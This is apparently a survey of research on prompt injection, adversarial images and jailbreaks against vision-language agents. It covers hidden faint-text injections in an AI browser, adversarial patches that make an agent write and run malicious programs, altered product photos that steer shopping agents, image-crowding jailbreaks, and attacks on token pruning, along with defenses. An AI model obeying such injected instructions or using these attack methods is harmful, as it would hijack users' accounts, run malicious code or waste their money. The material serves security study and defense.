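| Amazon | 5.6 | 4.4 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 | 12.2 | 59.4 | 36.7 |
| BBC News | 1.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| Messenger | 53.9 | 51.3 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| Email | 46.2 | 44.9 | 38.5 | 37.2 |

On Amazon, Sonnet 3.7 attempted the harmful task more than eight times as often as Sonnet 3.5. Both models came out before Anthropic raised the cap, so weaker vision doesn't explain the older model's lower rate. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognized the attack in 64.4 percent of runs, compared with 16.7 percent for Sonnet 3.7.

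The user's request can matter just as much. When Cao and colleagues asked an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, it attempted the attacker's task 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when they asked it to summarize emails. They suggest that an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages.

A low rate of completed attacks may also just mean the agent is incompetent. UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate computers, accepted the attackers' tasks but lacked the ability to finish them. A version with better vision might complete more of these tasks and look less safe, even if it was no more likely to accept them.

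### Faint text in Comet

The best-known attack of this kind on a real product hid the text with color. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both researchers work at Brave, which makes a competing browser. They placed instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, where a person would hardly see them. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet's assistant treated the text as commands and carried them out with its browser tools.

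Such an assistant acts with the user's logins, so a successful attack could reach a bank account or a mailbox. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. They demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate.

The case shows that a person and an AI browser can see different things on the same page, but it is weak evidence about resolution. The text was hard to see because of its low contrast, and nothing in the account suggests that it was small. Chaikin and Sahib also couldn't tell whether the model read the screenshot itself or received text extracted by separate recognition software. If that software worked on the full-size screenshot, as it could have, the model's resolution cap would offer no protection.

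Another AI browser, Fellou, partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask it to open the attacker's page, because the browser then sent the page's content to the model. Chaikin and Sahib trace both flaws to the same design error, a failure to separate the user's request from untrusted web content. Lowering the image resolution would not have fixed this error.

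### Claude before and after the higher cap

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures for comparing models from before and after an increase in image resolution. It tests the models with Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model's responses. The computer-use test has 14 cases in which the model operates a graphical interface.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the models reasoning before they act. The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single attack works, and the 200-attempt rate is the share of test cases in which at least one of 200 attacks works. The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, and the others come from the later card for Opus 4.8.

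| Model | Resolution cap | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Older | 28.0 | 78.6 | 17.3 | 64.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Older | 17.8 | 78.6 | 9.7 | 57.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Older | 12.0 | 42.9 | 6.2 | 64.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | Newer | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer | 7.1 | 50.0 | 5.1 | 57.1 |

The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is large, but it isn't clear from the two cards that both models faced the same version of the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 is a safer comparison because it has the older cap and faced the same attacker as Opus 4.7. That attacker succeeded 12.0 percent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.7.

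Opus 4.7's remaining weakness was concentrated in one of the 14 test cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 7.1 percent of cases, or one in 14. If Anthropic ran 200 attempts in each case, the unrounded success rate of 0.46 percent means that all 13 successes in 2,800 attempts came from that one case. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed in about 61 percent of cases.

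Opus 4.7 almost certainly had sharper vision than its predecessor. All Things How lists a rise from 54.5 to 98.5 percent on a visual acuity test by the security company XBOW. Yet fewer attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7, so sharper vision does not always make a model more likely to obey hidden instructions.

The test doesn't show that the higher cap is harmless. The Opus 4.6 card describes the injections as "always discoverable" and the scenarios as simplified, so the test can't reveal much about text that only a sharper model would find. Anthropic's account also omits the screen size. If it was 1,280 by 720 pixels, one of the sizes Anthropic recommends for agents, neither cap would have shrunk the screenshots, and both models would have received the same pixels.

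According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 also splits text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, reasons longer at high effort settings and follows instructions more literally. The last change could have made injections more effective, so something else in its training probably made the model resist them. External safeguards can't explain the drop, which is just as clear in the columns without them.

Anthropic's coding tests support this explanation. Coding agents work mainly with text, so an image cap should hardly affect them. Single attacks succeeded 12.7 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.6, 2.3 percent on Opus 4.7 and 7.0 percent on Opus 4.8. The models still rank in the same order as in the computer-use test, and the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are almost the same in both tests. The models seem to differ in how well they resist injected instructions in general, whether in text or in images.

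Opus 4.8 has the same cap as Opus 4.7, but single attacks on it succeeded about 15 times as often in the computer-use test, so the cap doesn't explain the difference between them.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in a test of browser agents. Professional attackers prepared injections for 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.3 percent of environments for Opus 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The attackers had developed these injections against Opus 4.7, which put that model at a disadvantage. The test also counted only injections that the model had viewed, so it would not show whether better vision led an agent to notice more of them.

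Comparing rates from different attack sets can be misleading. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 2.1 percent on an earlier set of browser attacks, while Opus 4.7 had a rate of 78.3 percent on a later set, by the same kind of count. The second rate is so much higher because the later attacks were much stronger, not because security collapsed.

Comparisons between kinds of agent can mislead in the same way. Anthropic had obtained a stronger attacker for its computer-use test of Opus 4.6, but VentureBeat wrote that the same attack never succeeded in a coding environment and succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in a graphical one. With the previous computer-use attacker, the attack success rate was also zero when Opus 4.6 reasoned before acting.

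Comparing different companies' models is even harder. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week competition in which experts attacked Claude and other companies' models in 12 scenarios. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks better than all comparable models from competitors. The scenarios covered tool use, coding and browsing, but not control of a whole computer, and the competitors' models ran with whatever safeguards their makers had built in.

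The next generation, Claude Opus 5, did better again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. This is a smaller improvement than it seems, because Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in 129 environments when it ran with safeguards and without prior reasoning. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent on Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent on Opus 5.

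### Zooming past the cap

The cap affects an agent differently if the agent can zoom. If the software keeps the original screenshot, it can crop the screenshot and send the crop as a new image, and the cap then applies to the crop.

Take the earlier example of 20-pixel text in a 4K screenshot. Anthropic's published limits give the following heights in pixels.

| What the agent receives | Text height, older cap | Text height, newer cap |
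|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| A quarter of the screen | 15.2 | 20 |
| A sixteenth of the screen | 20 | 20 |

A model with the older cap that zooms in on a quarter of the screen gets larger letters than a model with the newer cap that looks at the whole screen once. Based on Cisco's font-size results, that would make partly readable text fully readable. A lower cap therefore protects an agent from small text only where it doesn't zoom in. But if the software crops an image it has already shrunk, zooming enlarges the text without restoring any detail.

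Zooming may also change how likely an agent is to accept what it reads. In a close-up, an injected line takes up more of the image and has less text around it. An attacker could try to make the agent zoom in by placing small text next to a button it needs. But an agent could also zoom in to check a suspicious button or address before clicking. Neither Cao and colleagues' benchmark nor Anthropic's published comparison tests the same agent with and without zooming, so the size of these effects is unknown.

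### Altered images that change what an agent does

An attacker can also hijack an agent with computed pixel changes that contain no text. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, in either a desktop wallpaper or a social media post. The changes made an agent based on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model, write a complete malicious program, which the agent's software then ran. One program filled the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website.

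Patches computed for a single request and screenshot never worked on other screenshots. Patches computed across 12 requests and 12 screenshots worked every time on new requests and new screenshots when the model was set to choose its most likely output. At a more random setting, they worked 75 to 90 percent of the time. They worked less often on new screenshots when the agent first had to find its way to the social media site, succeeding 42 and 67 percent of the time for the two programs.

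The patches did not work on models they weren't computed for. A single patch computed for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth. Someone attacking Claude or GPT would need a method that transfers better.

Aichberger and colleagues included an approximation of the resizing step in their search. They didn't vary the resolution, but Anthropic's limits show roughly how many more pixels a higher cap would give an attacker. After resizing, a seventh of a 4K screenshot keeps about 170,000 pixels under the older Claude limit and 533,000 under the newer one. The extra pixels give the attacker finer control, but even the older limit leaves more than three times as many as LLaVA received for an entire image.

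A seller usually controls much less of the screen, perhaps one product photo among many, and the page may place that photo in a different position each time. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by computing changes to one image while varying its position and the items around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. Their attack succeeded 91.9 percent of the time on average, on 2,250 tasks with six open models.

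The best earlier attack reached only 17.4 percent by this measure. Its developers tried to control the model's answer, but an agent's software interprets that answer before acting on it. The same answer, such as "click item 21," can refer to a different product when the page reloads. Low rates in older studies may therefore reflect attacks that ignored this step, and they don't prove that the agents were robust. Han and colleagues had full access to the agent's code and a model's weights while computing the images, though some of the attacks also worked on other models.

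Changes to a product photo can also mislead a shopping agent about value. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) built 200 scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each offered one item for $10 to $50 and another for $200 to $2,000, and the user asked for the cheaper one. The researchers altered the photo of the more expensive item, changing each color value by at most 8/255. They trained the alteration to bring the encoder's summary of the photo closer to those of 500 cheap household goods and to make the agent click on the expensive item.

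Under attack, one agent chose the expensive item in 82 percent of scenarios and another in 79 percent, compared with 4 percent for each without an attack. Random noise of the same strength raised the first agent's rate only to 7 percent, and a visible "Best Deal" label raised it to 32 percent. In some of the successful attacks, the agent mentioned the high price but still described the item as good value, so being able to read the price did not always prevent the attack from working.

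On commercial models, the altered photos succeeded 41 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 39 percent against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models only had to name a point to click in a single screenshot, which is much simpler than completing a purchase. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the layout of the page.

Qian and Kang then tried the attack on other encoders. It succeeded 82 percent of the time on CLIP, 52 percent on EVA-CLIP, 45 percent on SigLIP and 39 percent on InternViT. This fits the view that the encoder matters, but they had designed the attack for CLIP-type encoders, so the others may simply differ from CLIP rather than be more robust. An agent choosing at random between the two items would also pick the expensive one about half the time, so the lower rates could mean that the photo confused the agent without steering it. Qian and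 Kang did not vary resolution in this probe.

### Defenses and their costs

Cao and colleagues added a warning about injected instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives. The warning lowered the attack success rate for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others.

A defense can also look strong only because the attacker hasn't adapted to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The button started a malicious download or led to a page the attacker controlled. The link appeared only in the page's code, so an agent or detector that sees only the screenshot couldn't read it at any resolution.

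The researchers first used fixed pop-ups, then let a language model rewrite them for up to ten rounds using feedback from each defense. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a screenshot-only agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B completed the harmful action.

| Defense | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | Not tested |
| WARD-2B, a model that screens pages | 91.5 | 96.1 |
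| SnapGuard, which checks image patterns and wording | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 36.9 | 69.8 |

SnapGuard's result with fixed pop-ups also depends on how success is defined. In runs that involved a landing page, the agent reached the attacker's page 76.7 percent of the time but never interacted with it, because the detector raised an alarm first. These runs would count as successful attacks if the measure were visits, but not if it were stolen logins. All the completed attacks were downloads that needed only one click.

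Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which an attacker can influence by changing the background. Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. This reduced completed attacks to zero, but the detector then raised false alarms on 38.9 percent of harmless pop-ups shown to screenshot agents and 76.7 percent of those shown to browser-use agents.

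For the shopping agents, a separate check on facts worked better than compressing images or using a more robust encoder. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 82 to 72 percent, and an encoder trained to resist altered images lowered it to 58 percent. Qian and Kang then required the agent to verify critical constraints such as the price before acting, which lowered the rate to 12 percent. Combining this check with the robust encoder lowered it to 9 percent, but accuracy without an attack fell from 96 to 87 percent. In a small additional test, the attack succeeded 13 percent of the time against agents that read the page's code instead of a screenshot.

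Giving an agent a list of page elements as well as screenshots doesn't protect it from persuasive pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues' browser-use agent received both, and without a defense, 89.3 percent of the attacks on it succeeded, almost as many as on the screenshot-only agent. Aichberger and colleagues propose, but did not test, a checker that altered pixels could not influence directly because it sees only the user's request and the agent's next action.

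Better product safeguards can make attacks less successful without any change to the model or its vision. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, 8.0 percent of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Safeguards are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.8, they lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 7.1 to 5.1 percent, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 8 of the 14 test cases.

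## What do more visual tokens add to the risk?

A model can receive more visual tokens without receiving more pixels, because developers choose how many pixels each token covers and whether to merge or discard tokens later. There is little evidence that a higher token count by itself makes a model easier to mislead. When researchers varied the number of tokens a vision-language model kept, attacks usually worked better with fewer tokens. But every extra token adds to the computation an image requires, and some ways of reducing that computation create new weaknesses.

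### How much output one token can control

An attacker who controls more of a model's input may be able to dictate more of its output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this on small language models that accept only text. Fort altered the vectors that stand for the first few tokens, searching for changes that would make the model produce a particular sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that the attack could force in half of the attempts followed the relation

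$$t_{\max} = \kappa \, \frac{f a}{n}$$

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each vector under the attacker's control, and n is the number of texts on which the same change has to work. The constant κ, the attack multiplier, differs between models. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters it was about 128, so an attacker who altered one token's vector could dictate about 128 tokens of output. Fort varied a from one to eight, and the length of the forced output grew in proportion.

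Fort argues that attacks succeed when the attacker's input has many more dimensions than the output they want to control. The 1.4-billion-parameter model represents each token as 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits. Picking one output token from its vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits. The attacker needed about 16 bits of input to control each bit of output. The table gives this ratio for several models.

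| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per altered vector | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

The ratio stays within a fairly narrow range for the Pythia models, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Phi-1 is about three times as resistant as the Pythia model whose vectors have the same number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions isn't the only factor.

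Attackers who could only replace text tokens had much less control. In the smallest Pythia model, they needed about eight input tokens to force one output token. This difference matters for images because visual tokens reach the language model as vectors that don't have to match any vocabulary entry.

If the relation held for images with a multiplier of 100, an attacker could use the first LLaVA's 256 visual tokens to dictate 25,600 tokens of output. Most attacks need a few hundred at most, so raising the number of visual tokens to 4,784 would make little practical difference.

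However, Fort placed no limit on the size of the changes to the vectors, whereas an attacker who alters an image controls only its pixels. As a rough estimate, if each color value can change by up to 8/255, it has at most 17 possible settings, so the 588 values in a 14-by-14-pixel patch can carry about 2,400 bits. That is 7 percent of the 32,768 bits in a vector of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. If one token covers four patches, the pixels can carry about 9,600 bits, or 29 percent.

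In both cases, the attacker can set fewer bits in the pixels than the vectors could carry. Dividing the same pixels among four times as many tokens would not give the attacker more settings to choose from. By this reasoning, control over the output depends more on the number of pixels and the perturbation budget than on the number of tokens. The calculation is crude, because an encoder doesn't preserve every pixel change. Fort tested no images and left attacks with limited changes to future work.

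### Crowded images and jailbreaks

Models might also refuse harmful requests less often when an image contains too much to process. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2026) calls this information overloading. The paper's basic attack, INFER, splits a harmful request into a harmless-sounding instruction and a harmful phrase, and writes both into the image. The typed prompt only tells the model to find the instruction in the image and respond to it, so the model must follow a chain of references to understand the request. A stronger version, INFER+, adds written rules for the answer and repeats the picture and its text in a branching layout. An automated search picks the rules and layout that make an open model least certain about the first word of its answer.

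INFER+ succeeded on average 88.6 percent of the time on five open models and 84.0 percent on three commercial ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), compared with 63.3 and 56.5 percent for CS-DJ, the strongest competing attack. The commercial models were small ones from 2025, so the result may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. INFER+ combines a crowded image with the simpler INFER prompt. If a success with either counts, some of its advantage comes from having two attempts.

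The study never varied the number of visual tokens on its own, but one experiment came close to holding it constant. Zhang and colleagues compared simple harmful prompts with complex ones that had text below the picture, and added a blank area below the simple pictures to make the images the same size. Models refused the complex prompts less often and were less certain when they did refuse. Images of the same size normally produce the same number of visual tokens, so the difference must have come from the image's content or from the wording of the typed prompt, which also changed.

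The researchers then removed parts of INFER+ one at a time. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images.

| Model | Full attack | No branching layout | No written rules | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 74.5 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.3 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 83.9 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 80.9 |
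| InternVL2 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 87.4 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 |

Removing the branching layout, the part that most directly crowds the image, lowered the success rate by only 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The effect of token count alone could be even smaller, because the layout also changes the size and position of the text.

A defense prompt written for attacks that put text in images was much more effective. It reduced INFER+'s success rate on the same requests from 74.5 to 12.6 percent on Qwen3-VL and from 83.9 to 40.3 percent on InternVL3.5. The prompt did not remove any visual tokens, so it should not have restored so many refusals if the images had simply exceeded the models' capacity.

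In cases where the model refused, Zhang and colleagues also blocked the flow of information from parts of the image to the typed prompt. Blocking the same area reduced the probability of a refusal more when it contained text than when it was blank. They interpret this as a sign of heavier processing. A simpler explanation is that only the text contained evidence of harm.

Researchers could test the effect of token count directly by adding blank space around a fixed attack image, which would increase the number of tokens without changing the message or shrinking the letters. They would have to keep the padded image below the resolution cap so that the software didn't resize it.

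### How models discard tokens

In a language model, attention lets each token draw on all earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 256 to 4,784 visual tokens multiplies the attention computation among them by about 350. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* that visual tokens often make up about 80 percent of the input in common tasks.

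Many of these tokens represent empty sky or blank paper. Pruning methods save cost by ranking the visual tokens, keeping the most important ones and discarding the rest. Some methods merge tokens instead. A common importance score for visual token j is the average attention it receives from a set T of text tokens:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} a_{ij}$$

Here a_ij measures how much text token i draws on visual token j. If the user asks about a traffic light, the tokens that show it should score highly. The model then keeps the K highest-scoring tokens. FastV prunes after the second layer of the language model. Other methods use attention scores from the vision encoder, which don't depend on the question.

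Pruning turns small differences in score into all-or-nothing decisions. If a slight change to the image pushes the traffic light's score just below the cutoff, the model may lose the traffic light entirely. Even random noise can have this effect. Zhang and colleagues added noise of up to 16/255 or 32/255 to images and asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL whether particular objects were present. The noise reduced performance more as the share of tokens kept fell from 100 to 10 percent.

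The researchers then gave the models the noisy image but made them keep the tokens they would have kept for the clean one. Performance returned almost to normal. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from the noise changing which tokens the models kept.

### Failures that appear only after pruning

An attack can damage the tokens that are likely to survive pruning, or change the ranking so that the wrong ones survive. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CAGE, which concentrates its changes on tokens likely to survive across many possible pruning settings and also tries to raise the ranking of the tokens it has damaged most. CAGE lowered the accuracy of pruned models more than an attack computed without accounting for pruning, so ordinary tests can make a pruned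 model look more robust than it is.

But a model that fails after pruning might have failed anyway. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same altered image through the model with and without pruning. They counted a failure as specific to pruning only if the model answered correctly with all its tokens but incorrectly after pruning. They also excluded questions that the model got wrong either way before the attack.

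Their own attack, CIRA, uses only the model's vision encoder. It lowers the ranking of the original image's most important tokens but is designed to preserve their content, so that the unpruned model can still answer. Li and colleagues tested it with a budget of 4/255 on LLaVA-1.5, which normally uses 576 visual tokens. The table gives the percentage of failures specific to pruning, averaged over three sets of questions.

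| Tokens kept | VisionZip | VisPruner | PruMerge | FastV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 24.1 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 128 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 29.6 | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| 64 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 24.1 |
| 32 | 26.9 | 23.2 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 28.8 |

This experiment varied the number of tokens directly, using the same altered images throughout. With every pruning method, the failure rate rose as the model kept fewer tokens. The attack made the unpruned model fail on only 6.9 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A company that tested the full model and then deployed a pruned version to save money would miss most of the pruned version's failures.

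The experiment always started with 576 tokens, so it can't show whether the number or the share of surviving tokens matters more. Keeping 192 tokens means keeping a third of the total in LLaVA-1.5 but only 4 percent in the largest Claude image.

Which tokens a model keeps also matters when their number stays the same. Li and colleagues took failures caused by a different attack and swapped a small share of the tokens that the model had kept for ones it had discarded. Swapping 7.5 percent at random corrected 17.4 percent of the failures. Swapping the same number of tokens, chosen for how strongly they supported the correct answer, corrected 42.0 percent. This method can't serve as a defense because it requires knowing the correct answer, but it shows that the discarded tokens often contained usable evidence.

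By this measure, the earlier attacks look much less specific to pruning. CAGE caused pruning-specific failures 5.9 percent of the time but made the unpruned model fail 50.2 percent of the time, so most of its damage did not depend on pruning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had also developed an attack on the ranking, CAA, and reported an average "compression sensitivity gap" of 47.61 percent, compared with 2.36 percent for earlier attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests, CAA caused pruning-specific failures only 3.2 percent of the time. The two measures differ, and Li and colleagues reused each image across pruning methods and token counts instead of adapting it to each one. But CAA did no better with FastV, even though FastV prunes at the layer where Li and colleagues had computed the attack. The apparent size of the risk depends on the setup.

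Li and colleagues also tried to make the ranking more stable. Their defense shifts the image by seven pixels in different directions, ranks the tokens in each of four versions and averages the ranks. With VisionZip, the defense reduced CIRA's average rate of pruning-specific failures from 18.2 to 3.4 percent. When the attacker optimized the image for all four versions, the rate with the defense rose to 12.7 percent, compared with 17.0 percent without it.

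### When discarding tokens helps

Pruning can also remove tokens that help an attacker. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that some visual tokens match nothing the language model learned from text and interfere with its safety training. In the model's middle layers, they discard the tokens that receive the least attention from the second half of the prompt.

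On three collections of jailbreak attempts, this raised the average refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL from 20.4 to 33.7 percent and that of LLaVA-OneVision from 15.5 to 24.4 percent. Used alongside another defense, AdaShield, it raised the refusal rate in one test from 72.0 to 93.8 percent. With this defense alone, however, Qwen2.5-VL still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the attempts.

Other pruning methods had mixed effects. FastV raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 8.5 to 29.8 percent on one collection but lowered it from 19.0 percent to zero on another. Refusals fell sharply when Gu and colleagues reversed their own rule and discarded the tokens most closely related to the text. The choice of layer also mattered. Gu and colleagues selected the best layers and pruning ratios on validation data, though they report that one fixed layer also worked well across several tests.

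These results don't contradict the attacks on pruning, because the studies measure different things. Pruning may make a model more likely to miss an object and more likely to refuse a harmful request. Both effects depend heavily on which tokens the model discards, so the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to the model's security.

### Images that cause very long answers

An attacker may want to waste a company's computing power instead of changing what a model does. In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that a model gives a normal answer and then keeps producing special tokens that the software hides from the user. The user notices only a delay, but the company pays for the extra computation. An earlier attack, Verbose Images, also lengthened answers, but with visible repetition. The table gives the average output length in tokens.

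| Model | Unaltered image | Verbose Images | Hidden Tail | Visible part of Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80 | 475 | 1,543 | 160 |
| MiMo-VL | 324 | 1,224 | 1,831 | 468 |
| Gemma 3 | 212 | 1,079 | 1,495 | 298 |

Hidden Tail made Qwen2.5-VL's output 19.2 times as long and its response time 18.1 times as long. The attack also worked with questions the researchers had not used to compute the image, so an attacker could post one picture online for users or search tools to find.

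The evidence comes from only ten photographs, and the attacker had full access to each model. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual 8/255, so people might well notice the changes. Zhang and colleagues compared different models and attacks but did not vary the number of visual tokens. The extra computation comes from the length of the answer, so a small image could cause as much of it as a large one. A service could limit the damage by capping answer length or stopping the model when it repeats the same special token.

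Large images are expensive even without an attack. A 4K screenshot counts as 9,792 billed tokens on GPT-6 Astra, several times the number that Hidden Tail added to an answer. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the model generates output tokens one after another, so each generally takes more time. But an attacker who can make an agent open many large images can run up the user's bill without altering any pixels. A resolution cap limits the cost of each image but doesn't stop the agent from opening many of them.

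### What processing time reveals

Variable token counts can also leak information about a private image. With a grid of m by n tiles and the usual shrunken copy, a tiling model's encoder processes

$$N = m \times n + 1$$

pieces. A tall image with a one-by-two grid needs three pieces, and a square one with a two-by-two grid needs five. The square image therefore takes longer to process, and another program on the same computer can measure the difference.

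*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) tested this on models running locally, which people often choose to keep their images private. The attacker's program ran under the same user account as the model, without administrator rights or access to the model's memory. Square images took about 2.3 times as long to process as images with sides in a 1:2 ratio. The timings did not overlap, so the researchers could tell the two shapes apart every time.

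An image's shape reveals little by itself, and many private images have the same proportions. A tall image and a wide one that need the same number of tiles would probably take about the same time to process. Hadad and Guri therefore also measured how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small store of fast memory. This helped them distinguish visually dense images, such as X-rays, from sparse ones, such as text documents, even when the shapes matched. The cache signal was weaker on a processor with a larger cache, whereas the timing signal comes from the tiling method itself.

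The experiments used synthetic images and ran on ordinary processors, where timing differences could reach tens of seconds. These differences would probably be harder to measure on a faster graphics processor. The attacker also needs a program running on the victim's computer, so the result doesn't directly apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini running in a data center.

This leak depends on token counts that vary between images, not on high token counts. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same square, so it avoids the leak. A tiling model could process every image as if it needed the maximum number of tiles, but Hadad and Guri found that this slowed processing substantially. Preset token budgets that don't depend on an image's shape, such as those in Google's open Gemma models, might remove most of the timing signal with less slowdown.
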